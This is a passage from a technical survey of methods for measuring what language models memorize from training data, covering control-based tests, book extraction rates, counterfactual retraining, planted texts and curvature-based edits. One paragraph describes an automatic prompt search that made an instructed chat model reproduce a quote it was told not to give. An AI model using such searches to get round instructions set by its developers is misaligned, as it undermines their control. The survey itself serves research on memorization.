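With 99 controls and a rate of 1%, K is 1, so a candidate has to beat every control. With a rate of 0.5%, K is 0.5, which rounds down to zero, so no candidate can pass, even one that the model produces every time. An unseen passage would come first out of 100 by luck once in 100 trials, so 99 controls can't support a rate below 1%. A rate of 0.5% would require at least 199 controls.

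The test also avoids counting repetition as memory. When a prompt asks the model to repeat a text, the controls score as high as the candidates, so the threshold rises and almost no candidates pass. The same happens with any other prompt that makes seen and unseen text equally easy to produce.

The guarantee is an average over all the sets of controls the researchers might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate of false claims for any one set has a 44% chance of being above the target, though it will usually be below 0.2%. The guarantee applies to one passage at a time, so testing 5,000 unseen passages at a rate of 0.1% would produce about five false claims on average.

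### Results for Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and 5,000 from articles dated 2024, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Each passage had a 50-token prefix and a suffix of either 10 or 50 tokens.

| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
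| False-positive floor, set by the unseen passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability threshold at a false-positive rate of about 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that threshold, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

With greedy decoding, the score can only be yes or no, so the researchers can't choose the false-positive rate and have to accept the rate measured on the controls. For 10-token suffixes, the model reproduces text it never saw at about 24% of the apparent extraction rate. The comparison doesn't show which of the reproduced passages were guesses. For 50-token suffixes, the false-positive rate comes from a single control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

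When Cooper and colleagues held the false-positive rate at about 0.1%, 50-token suffixes revealed more memorization than 10-token ones. Subtracting the floor from the greedy rates gives the opposite order, 5.7 percentage points for the shorter suffixes and 0.7 for the longer, but those figures come from tests with very different false-positive rates. Many unseen 10-token suffixes are so predictable that a candidate needs a probability above 0.95 to stand out from them. A 50-token candidate stands out at about one in 100,000, because hardly any unseen suffix of that length has a substantial probability.

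Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained older text, and most of these were among the highest-scoring. These controls raised the threshold for counting a passage as memorized, so the test missed some memorized passages. At the strictest false-positive rate, about 0.02%, removing the 12 controls raised the estimated share of memorized passages from 0.44% to 3.06%.

Larger models repeat more of their training data, but they are also better at guessing. The comparison helps account for this because each model's threshold rises with its ability to guess the controls. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the estimated share of memorized passages still rose with model size, from 7.6% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to 9.1% for the 13-billion and 11.4% for the 32-billion version. At a rate of 0.1%, the estimate was 3.7% for both larger models.

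Cooper criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) for making no such comparison. The study reports that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of texts) lets users extract large parts of copyrighted books. It counted matches of as few as five words, and its prompts summarised the plot of each target passage. It discarded five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but a model could still assemble a match from names and phrases scattered through the summary. Without results for unseen books, readers cannot tell how much of the reported extraction came from guessing or from the prompts.

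### Results for whole books

Cooper and colleagues measured how much of a particular book a model has memorized by pairing books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. They calculated the probability the model gave to overlapping 50-token stretches throughout each book, given the 50 tokens before each stretch. They used the highest probability in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten, as the threshold for memorization in the older one.

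They first had to remove quotations from the newer books. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeats lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the model's training data.

| Book in the training data | Newer book | Threshold | Share of the older book above it | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
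| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | – |

A threshold of 10⁻²¹ is stricter than it looks, because over 50 tokens it corresponds to an average probability of about 0.38 per token. With quotations excluded, no passage of *The Secret of Secrets* exceeded that threshold, even though the book belongs to the same series as *The Da Vinci Code* and shares characters with it.

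This comparison has no certified false-positive rate. Neighbouring stretches share most of their text, so they are not independent samples, and each threshold depends on a single book. Another Dan Brown novel might contain a more predictable sentence and set a higher threshold. It is somewhat reassuring that more than half of *The Da Vinci Code* would still pass if the threshold were 100,000 times higher (last column of the table).

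*Killer Instinct* came from the same collection of training books as the others, but only one stretch of it passed. Being in the training data is therefore not enough to make a book detectable this way.

### Memorized and extractable text

Most of the text above these thresholds would never appear in practice. If a model has a probability p of producing a passage on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

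1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of producing the text at least once, a model needs about 3 ÷ p attempts, where p is the probability of producing it in a single attempt. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, that is 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

Cooper and colleagues therefore call a text extractably memorized only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and a fixed procedure would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts. With an illustrative limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, compared with the 68.5% that counts as memorized. The limit applies to each stretch of text separately. Each prompt is the preceding 50 tokens of the real book, so a user without a copy would find it much harder to obtain the same text.

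Someone worried about leaks will care mostly about the smaller figure. The larger one is better evidence of what training left in the model. That evidence also bears on whether the model itself contains a copy in the legal sense, a question Lemley and Cooper (2026) discuss in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*.

### Near-verbatim copies

Exact matching undercounts both kinds of text. In the *Great Gatsby* example, a reader would regard the version with the ellipsis as the same passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of all continuations within a small edit distance of the original, usually five tokens.

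The researchers can't directly calculate the total probability of all continuations close enough to the original. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two places. Estimating the total by sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage. Instead, they use a form of beam search with 20 candidates, which takes about as much computation as 20 samples. It returns up to 800 complete continuations with their exact probabilities, and the researchers add up the probabilities of those that are close enough. The result is a lower bound, because the search may miss some variants. For the *Great Gatsby* passage it is 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

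On Wikipedia passages, with a cut-off of 0.001, allowing up to five edits raised the extraction rate of OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. The rate for unseen articles stayed close to zero, so the increase was not just from more guesses. The effect was larger for *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, where 1,606 more passages became extractable. Under top-k sampling, the model had no chance of producing 1,289 of these exactly. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash, and may reflect different editions of the novel.

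For *The Da Vinci Code*, counting near-verbatim text raises the share extractable within 100,000 attempts from 12.3% to 18.7%. Beam search recovered near-verbatim text covering 17.1% of the book, including 2.3% that random sampling would not reliably reach in 100,000 attempts. How much of a book is extractable therefore depends on the number of attempts and the search method.

### Prior-aware memorization

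Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a measure that needs no unseen text. A model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder, even if that exact sentence is in the corpus. They therefore compare the suffix's probability after its own prefix with its average probability after unrelated prompts. A sequence counts as memorized if

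P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) ÷ P(s) > n

where P(s) is the average over prompts drawn at random from the training data (5,000 in their main experiments). The first condition removes text that the model is unlikely to produce anyway. The second removes text that it would produce almost anywhere.

In the largest models tested from two Meta families, OPT and Llama, 55% to 90% of the sequences that would count as memorized under an ordinary extraction test failed the second condition. The 90% figure comes from suffixes only four tokens long, all of them names of people, places or organisations. Even with 50-token suffixes, in a set of sequences that each occur only once in the Pile, about 40% of those that met the first condition failed the second.

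To check the ratio, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text and retrained it 50 times, each time leaving out one sequence. The ratio correlated at 0.71 with the effect of leaving the sequence out. That is respectable for a measure that needs no retraining, but 50 sequences and one small model are limited evidence that it works for much larger models.

The measure can mislead when a suffix is rare in general but easy to predict from its prefix. After a list of the numbers from 181 to 190, a model will almost certainly continue with 191, 192 and so on, but it will hardly ever write that sequence after an unrelated prompt. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore very large, even though the model only has to count. Matched controls would include other numbered lists, which would score just as high.

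The value of n is also hard to justify. Tiwari and colleagues set it for each model by averaging the ratio over suffixes they considered easy to predict, and they acknowledge that this does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

### Adversarial compression

Another approach asks how short a prompt can be and still make the model produce the text. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, define a ratio:

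compression ratio = tokens in the text ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

They treat a text from the training data as memorized if the ratio is above 1. They look for short prompts with an automatic search that swaps tokens to make the target more probable. The search starts with five random tokens, removes one after each success and adds five after each failure. The prompts it finds are usually gibberish.

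The method is useful for models that developers have instructed or trained not to repeat something. An instruction not to give famous quotes stopped Llama 2 7B Chat from producing one when asked, but the search still found a couple of extra tokens that made the model produce the quote. A test based on ordinary prompts would have missed this.

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked for false positives with 100 random strings and with news sentences published after the models' training. They never found a prompt shorter than its target and concluded that the method was robust. But they ran those checks only on Pythia models, and neither kind of text resembles the famous quotations the method was meant to detect.

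Cooper and colleagues tested a more closely matched pair of quotations on Llama 2 13B. The hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" is 17 tokens long, and the search found a 14-token prompt, a ratio of 1.21. A remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson during the 2026 NBA Finals is 23 tokens long, and the search found a 22-token prompt, a ratio of 1.05. The rule therefore classifies Brunson's remark as memorized, even though he made it long after the model was trained.

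The Brunson prompt contained several words from the remark, including "worst", "think" and "scenario", which the method allows. Cooper and colleagues also had to relax the definition of success, because prompts that the original software accepted often failed to produce the text. They required an average probability of at least 0.9 per token, so the model would produce the whole 23-token sentence at least about 9% of the time. The result shows that a ratio slightly above 1 is weak evidence, although the relaxed definition means that it is not a strict counterexample to the original one.

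This is expected because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a freely chosen prompt token can carry about 15 bits of information, while a language model needs far fewer to encode a typical token of English. A prompt one token shorter than its target can therefore hold all the target's information. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by counting bits instead of tokens. A long quotation that appears after two or three unrelated tokens would be much better evidence of memorization, unless it is something like the numbers from 1 to 1,000, which Schwarzschild and colleagues set aside as a grey area.

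### Finding suitable controls

The conformal test's guarantee depends on the quality of its controls. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so a test of his stories has to use other detective fiction or general prose. If that text is less predictable than a new Holmes story would have been, the threshold will be too low and false claims will exceed the stated rate. Controls that contain training text make the threshold too high, as they did with Wikipedia. Using only text published after the training cutoff doesn't fully prevent this, because new books and articles quote old ones. Cooper and colleagues also exclude near-duplicates of training text from their controls. They object that Liu and colleagues did not exclude near-duplicates when showing that models can complete text deleted from the training corpus.

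Using newer text as a control has another drawback. An article from 2024 may concern people and events that the model has never encountered, while an older article covers facts that hundreds of other training documents mention. The older article may then score higher partly because the model learned those facts elsewhere. This could explain a high score on a suffix that is mostly names and dates, but it would hardly explain one on fifty tokens of exact wording. Retraining the model without the article gives a stricter comparison, because both models are scored on the same passage.

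A failed test, like a failed extraction, does not rule out memorization, so the result for *Killer Instinct* is not evidence that Llama 3.1 retained nothing from the book.

All these measures concern wording, so they can miss a lemma that the model took from a single paper and restated in different notation. A search for matching text has the same limitation.

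## Training models with and without a text

Researchers can train some models on data that includes a text and others on data that leaves it out, then compare how well the two groups predict the text. This is the most direct way to test whether a model's predictions depend on having trained on the text, but it is usually also the most expensive.

### Counterfactual memorization

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorization of a text x as

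mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Researchers measure accuracy by giving a model the true text up to each point and counting how often its most probable next token is correct. They average over many models, each trained on a random part of the corpus, because chance in training makes any two runs differ somewhat.

| Accuracy with the text | Accuracy without it | Difference | Interpretation |
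|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | The models memorized the text |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | The models can reconstruct nearly all of it |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | They can reconstruct about half and memorized much of the rest |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | They hardly learned it at all |

In the second case, models that never saw the text still predict 90% of its tokens, so they must have learned to do so from the rest of the corpus. Reconstruction can therefore be defined precisely as what a model can predict of a text when it is trained by the same procedure with that text removed. This depends on what else the corpus contains, so a model might be able to reconstruct a text from one corpus but not from another.

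The gap between a model trained with a text and one trained without it depends on how researchers measure it. No natural cut-off separates memorized texts from reconstructed ones. Suppose the first model gives the tokens of a 50-token passage an average probability (geometric mean) of 0.95, and the second gives them 0.90. Over the whole passage, these multiply to about 0.077 and 0.005, so the first model is about fifteen times as likely to write it out in full. A small gap also doesn't rule out that the first model stored the text.

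### Why learning may require memorization

Zhang and colleagues adapted their definition from Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), which is about classifiers, programs that assign labels such as "bird" to pictures. A classifier has memorized a picture's label if it gives that label after training on that picture with its label, and probably would not otherwise. Classifiers often memorize even wrong labels, which seems useless.

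Feldman argues that classifiers have to memorize some training examples to be as accurate as possible. Most categories include a few common kinds of example and many rare ones, such as unusual species of bird or odd camera angles, so a training set of n examples will contain many kinds only once. Some of these kinds are so rare that they will probably never appear again. Others each make up about one in n of all examples, and together they are common enough to affect accuracy. Memorizing a lone example helps only if it belongs to the second group, but one example isn't enough to determine which group it belongs to, so the best strategy is to memorize examples from both.

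Not memorizing labels can raise a classifier's error rate substantially. In one of Feldman's calculations, there are 50,000 kinds of example, the training set has 50,000 examples, and the frequency of each kind is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the training examples are then the only ones of their kind. A classifier that failed to learn them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible classifier, which is about 15%. The argument applies only to labels that the rest of the data doesn't reveal, because a classifier that can reconstruct a label gains little from memorizing it.

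Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on image collections. Leaving out each of 50,000 pictures in turn would take millions of training runs to give reasonably precise estimates, so they instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the pictures. Every model counts as a "with" model for the pictures in its sample and a "without" model for the rest, so the same models provide estimates for every picture.

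On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training pictures had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing an equal number of random pictures. That difference is modest, but 1,462 test pictures each depended noticeably on at least one memorized training picture, and 1,298 of them on exactly one, which is more persuasive evidence. The two pictures in most of these pairs looked alike, as expected from Feldman's argument.

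*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare examples. If that is right, memorization can contribute to original work as well as to copying.

### Results from 400 models

Zhang and colleagues used the same sampling method for text. They took about two million documents from each of three collections: RealNews (news articles), C4 (web pages) and the English part of Wiki40B (Wikipedia). For each collection they trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models were therefore trained on any given document, and about 300 were not.

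| Document in RealNews | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|
| A report printed entirely in capital letters | 0.65 |
| A page that mixes English and Arabic | 0.58 |
| A recipe for pork soup with noodles | 0.58 |
| A news story about a suspended Texas student | 0.28 |
| A templated notice about new stock options | 0.04 |

The highest scores went mostly to oddly formatted text, such as tables, lists and passages in several languages. News reports of specific events came next. Texts with many near-duplicates scored low, including stock notices and the many Wikipedia entries stating that some place is "an unincorporated community" in Virginia. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them did not learn them.

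Among the roughly 38,000 RealNews documents with at least one near-duplicate, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower memorization scores (correlation −0.39). Extraction tests give the opposite result. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) cites a finding that models generate a sequence about 1,000 times as often when it appears ten times in the training data as when it appears once. These results are compatible because repetition makes a model more likely to produce a text but less dependent on any one copy. For this reason, Prashanth and colleagues expected that most recitation would not count as memorization under a counterfactual measure.

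The scores probably don't carry over to modern models. Zhang and colleagues trained for 60 passes over the data, although the models began to overfit after about five, whereas large language models usually train on most of their data only once or a few times. The small samples also matter, since a model trained on the other three-quarters of the documents might reconstruct more.

### Influence on other texts

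The same models can show whether a training document affects what a model does with a different text. Zhang and colleagues define the counterfactual influence of document x on text y as

infl(x → y) = average accuracy on y of models trained with x − average accuracy on y of models trained without x

A document's memorization score is its influence on itself. For most of the held-out news articles, no single training document had an influence much above zero. The exceptions usually had a near-copy in the training data. An identical training article with a slightly different web address had an influence of 0.38 on a held-out article about an archaeological dig in Israel. The influence was 0.07 between two accounts of the same ice hockey game that shared some sentences, and 0.04 between two reports of a turkey recall.

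The researchers also looked at 24,576 articles written by Grover, a larger model trained on all of RealNews. The strongest influences were about half as large as for the held-out articles. This test measured only how well the small models predicted Grover's articles with and without each document. Finding out whether Grover itself would have written them without that document would require retraining Grover.

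### Remaining copies and joint sources

Removing a document from the training data is a weak test if copies of it remain. When each model trains on a random quarter of the corpus, a document with ten near-duplicates has at least one of them in about 94% of the samples that leave it out. Its score will therefore be low whether the models can work out the text or learned it from a duplicate. Researchers may also have to delete partial matches, as Liu and colleagues did, because even heavily altered copies add to a model's memory of a text.

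The same problem can arise with texts that are not copies of each other. Suppose a model can answer a question if it was trained on either of two articles. A test that removes one document at a time would show no effect from either, so neither would seem to matter. If the model instead needs both articles, for example a definition from one and a lemma from the other, it could not answer without either one, and each would seem to deserve full credit.

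| | Influence of one article, removed from the full corpus | Influence of one article, using random quarters | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either article is enough | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The model needs both | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

Random samples avoid the zero in the first row because the other article is missing from three-quarters of them. But they also understate the importance of articles that matter only as a group. If fifty newspaper reports covered the same event, each report's measured influence would be close to zero even with random quarters of the data, although the model would have no information about the event if all fifty were missing.

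Researchers can remove whole groups of documents, such as every report of one event or all material on a dangerous subject, but they have to choose the groups in advance. Twenty possible sources can be combined in about a million ways. A low score for one document therefore shows that the model did not need it given the rest of the training data, but the model may still have drawn the answer from other sources rather than worked it out.

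The other main limit is computation. Training 400 models, each on a quarter of a corpus, takes about as much computation as training one model on the full corpus 100 times, which no developer would do for a leading model. Removing one text at a time takes less computation only if there are few texts to test. Tiwari and colleagues removed one text at a time, but their models had only 124 million parameters.

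Some methods avoid full retraining but are less reliable. Influence functions use calculus to estimate, without any retraining, how a model's parameters would change if a text were missing. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, point out that the method relies on mathematical conditions that language models typically don't meet. Feldman and Zhang tried retraining only the last layer of an image classifier, but this failed completely to detect memorized examples.

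### Planting texts in the corpus

Researchers who control the corpus can plant many texts in it and study them with a few training runs. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained pairs of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair was trained on the ordinary corpus, and the other on the same corpus with book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts inserted. They first removed documents that already matched these texts, then randomly assigned each text a number of copies, in most cases 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256.

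The texts with zero copies make better controls than newly published text, because they differ from the planted texts only by chance. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing planted texts from these controls by average probability per token in the largest model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Copies in training | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Test questions |
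|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One copy among 500 billion tokens left almost no trace by this measure. The same number of copies had more effect in the 100-billion-token corpus, so memorization depends on how large a share of the training data a text makes up. The result also depended on the test. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised its probability, but exact reproduction became more common only at sixteen.

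Some of the planted texts test memory for content as well as wording. Wei and colleagues trained other models on paraphrases of the invented biographies instead of exact copies. These models could still supply personal details. When given only a name, the 8-billion-parameter version did better than the model trained on many exact copies. But models trained on paraphrases of multiple-choice exam questions could not answer the originals. A model may therefore depend on a source for a fact without having memorized the source's wording, but this may not hold for every kind of content.

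The project used about 200,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips, which is a lot for academics but far less than retraining large models hundreds of times would take. The method's main drawback is that it works only for texts someone planted before training, so it can't be used to find out whether an existing commercial model depended on a particular article.

### Evidence from the order of training

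Wei and colleagues also found that memorization depends on when a text appears in training. A model with 1 billion parameters did not retain planted texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. It memorized more when the texts appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout. Researchers can therefore study memory in a single training run if the developer has saved copies of the model along the way and published the order of the data.

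Lesci and colleagues did this for Pythia with difference-in-differences, a method from economics. They compared the model's predictions before and after it trained on a group of texts, then subtracted the change on held-out texts over the same period:

memorization = change in score on the training texts − change in score on the held-out texts

The score is the log-probability the model assigns to a text. If it rises by 6 units on the training texts and 4 on the held-out texts, the estimated effect of training on those texts is 2 units. This estimate is valid only if, without training on them, the training texts' scores would have risen by the same amount on average as the held-out texts' scores.

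Memorization was stronger and lasted longer in larger models. The method detected no lasting memorization in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters. In most models, much of the initial effect disappeared by the end of the first pass through the corpus, and memorization was strongest for the last texts in that pass. Studies disagree about timing, and Satvaty and colleagues cite one that found more memorization early and late in training than in the middle.

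Lesci and colleagues object that averaging over retrained models measures what a kind of model tends to memorize, not what a particular model has memorized. Their own method measures memorization in a particular model, but only as an average over groups of texts. They sampled about 100 sequences from each block of 1,000 training steps, so they can't say how much the model depended on any one sequence.

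The order of the training texts also leaves a faint trace in the finished model. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, explains that a text's probability peaks shortly after the model trains on it and then falls gradually. In a test with OLMo 2 7B, the peak came about 25 steps after a single exposure. So at the end of training, texts from later in the run tend to have slightly higher probabilities. If another model is trained on the same texts in a different order, its probabilities show no such relationship to the first model's order.

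*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this trace to test whether one model derives from another. The correlation between a text's position in the training order and its probability was usually only 0.001 to 0.1. But with a million texts, chance alone would rarely give a correlation above 0.002, so even 0.01 is very strong evidence. For all but six of the more than 40 fine-tuned Pythia and OLMo models tested, the chance of an unrelated model giving such a strong result was about one in 100 million or less.

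They also found strong evidence that the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model labelled as trained on the deduplicated Pile was actually trained on the original version. This affects any comparison of that model's output with its documented corpus.

The test identifies which model another was derived from, but the trace it relies on is far too weak to show that a model's answer depended on one document. Potts adds that in pilot experiments, researchers could detect whether a model had trained on another model's output only when there was an enormous amount of it.

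### Counting stored information

Morris and colleagues treat counterfactual memorization as a special case of their measure, unintended memorization, which subtracts what a reference model can also predict. If the reference is a similar model trained without the text, the two measures involve much the same comparison, although Morris and colleagues count bits instead of correct tokens.

The researchers got their estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carried 11 bits, so each string contained 704 bits that no model could predict. After training, they calculated how many bits they would need to encode the strings using each model's probabilities, and counted the reduction from the original total as the amount that model had stored.

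They repeated this with more and more strings until the total stopped rising. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, the total levelled off at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 complete strings. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not hold memorized data.

Estimates of this figure vary. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment with random labels, and Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits. Training may also fail to find the most efficient way to store the data, so the amount the models stored in these experiments may be less than the most they could store.

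The subtraction is less accurate on ordinary text, because Morris and colleagues used reference models trained on a larger collection that included the texts under test. A reference model may have memorized some of those texts, and the method would then subtract part of the memory it is supposed to measure. Zhang and colleagues' "without" models avoid this problem, except where near-duplicates of a text remain in the training data.

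Morris and colleagues also trained models on larger and larger sets of web text, after carefully removing duplicates. With very small sets, the models could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. As the sets grew, the share of sequences they could complete fell until it almost matched the share for unseen text. At that point, generalization could account for essentially all the successful completions. The same conclusion does not follow for commercial models, because real training corpora still contain many repeated texts.

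## Evidence from inside the model

Retraining shows whether a model needed a text to produce an answer, but not how it produced the answer. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can look for traces of recall inside it, without relying on the model's explanation of where an answer came from.

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The model's parameters stay fixed after training, while its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, change with every text. Memory could leave traces in either the parameters or the activations.

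### Loss curvature

The loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when someone moves the parameters away from their trained values. Near a minimum, moving a distance d in a direction with curvature c raises the loss by about

½ × c × d²

The loss on a memorized text usually has very high curvature in some direction in parameter space. The model reproduces the text through a precise combination of parameter values, so a small change to those values can make the output wrong. The model tends to still predict text based on general patterns after the same change.

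Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* that the relationship between memorization and curvature reverses when curvature is averaged over many texts. Suppose 1,000 memorized texts each have a curvature of 100 in a direction of their own, and a general skill uses one direction that has a curvature of 1 for every text. Averaged over all the texts, each text's own direction has a curvature of only 0.1, while the shared direction still has 1. Removing the directions that are flat on average should therefore damage recall of memorized texts most.

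The researchers tried this on OLMo 2 7B. The model is too large to calculate every curvature exactly, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. For each matrix of parameters, K-FAC combines two smaller tables, one for the activations entering the matrix and one for the gradients at its output, which show how small changes there would affect the loss. The researchers split the matrices into components, kept the most curved ones, which together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They edited only the feed-forward parts of three of the model's 32 layers.

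| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word recall | 3–16% |

The original model reproduced 99.9% of the test passages, which Merullo and colleagues had chosen because it had memorized them. After the edit, it reproduced 3.4% of those from its corpus and 16.1% of a set of historical quotations. With a competing method that needs a list of texts to remove, the model did nearly as well on the corpus passages, at 6.0%, but still reproduced 60.0% of the quotations. Merullo and colleagues' edit needs no such list, although they used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

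The gap between open-book and closed-book results suggests that the edit damaged the model's ability to retrieve facts more than its ability to read and use them. Accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of fact. It dropped by 78% for companies' chief executives but hardly changed for countries' largest cities.

Arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one problem, three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original and got all three numbers right, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. It may have lost a stored sum or precise machinery for addition that few other tasks use, and Merullo and colleagues can't tell which. Flat directions are therefore evidence of specialised use, of which memory is only one kind.

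The evidence is clearer for an image classifier that the researchers trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. It could learn those labels only by memorizing them. After the edit, the classifier gave the memorized label to 3.5% of these pictures, down from 81.6%, and the correct label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%.

A simpler edit that didn't use curvature suppressed recall about as well in OLMo 2 7B, though it did worse on quotations in a smaller model. Successfully removing memorized text therefore doesn't prove that curvature is the best way to identify it. These results also don't provide a test for single outputs. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that, in image generators, a related kind of curvature could show when a model began to memorize but not how often it copied a particular picture.

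### Attention patterns

*Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, 2025) tested whether Prashanth and colleagues' categories of recitation, reconstruction and recollection look different in a model's attention weights. These weights set how much each token draws on each earlier one, and unlike parameters, they change with every text. For a 64-token sequence, they form triangular tables that a program can treat as pictures, where a repeated phrase, for example, appears as a diagonal stripe.

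The researchers trained image classifiers to identify a sequence's category from these tables in three Pythia models. They compared 54 ways of dividing the sequences into categories and judged each by the F1 score of its worst category. The F1 score falls when a classifier misses members of a category or wrongly includes other sequences. The last column adjusts for chance, since guessing is easier with fewer categories.

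| Categories | Lowest F1 | Progress from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Not memorized, recitation, reconstruction, recollection | 64.7% | 53% |
| Best set of four | 72.8% | 64% |
| Not memorized, reconstruction, all other memorized text | 87.7% | 82% |
| Not memorized, guess, recall | 89.0% | 84% |

Dentan and colleagues recommend dividing memorized sequences into two categories. A "guess" is a sequence whose second half is largely predictable from its first, and "recall" covers the rest. Guesses mostly involved the model's lower layers, while recall relied on links between neighbouring tokens in the upper layers.

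The table shows that the original scheme works almost as well as the new one if it keeps Prashanth and colleagues' definition of reconstruction and merges the other two kinds of memorized text, recitation and recollection. Only the division between those two, at six duplicates, fails.

Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorization after only a few exposures may be an illusion. Near-copies that weren't counted could explain such cases, but attention patterns alone can't show that they do, because a model could store one text after two exposures and another after a thousand, then produce both by the same mechanism. The study also didn't examine the feed-forward layers, where Merullo and colleagues made their edit.

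A classifier may also be recognising the kind of text instead of the way the model produces it, since repetitive text produces diagonal stripes simply by repeating. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) discusses a finding that a single direction in a model's activations can separate reasoning questions from factual ones, but the same doubt applies to that finding.

Changing a model's internal activity is a better test than observing it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) altered ten neurons linked to answering test questions that had leaked into the training data. This affected answers to the leaked questions but had no systematic effect on a set without leaks. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) planted misleading information in models' memories and found that it had less effect on mathematics problems, which suggests the models were working through the steps. This is compatible with the sheep example,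 where the model kept the method but not the final sum.

However, a model that writes out its reasoning may still be recalling the answer rather than working it out. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that on factual questions, models' reasoning mostly listed possible answers and related facts, and rarely contained multi-step deductions. Giving those facts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash improved its answers even with reasoning turned off. The facts seem to have helped the model recall answers it could not retrieve directly.

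### Influence functions and procedural knowledge

Researchers can also work backwards from an answer to the training texts that made it more probable. Influence functions, which avoid retraining, consider a very small change in how much a text x counts in training and calculate its effect on an output y. Apart from a constant factor, the estimate is

influence of x on y ≈ g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x)

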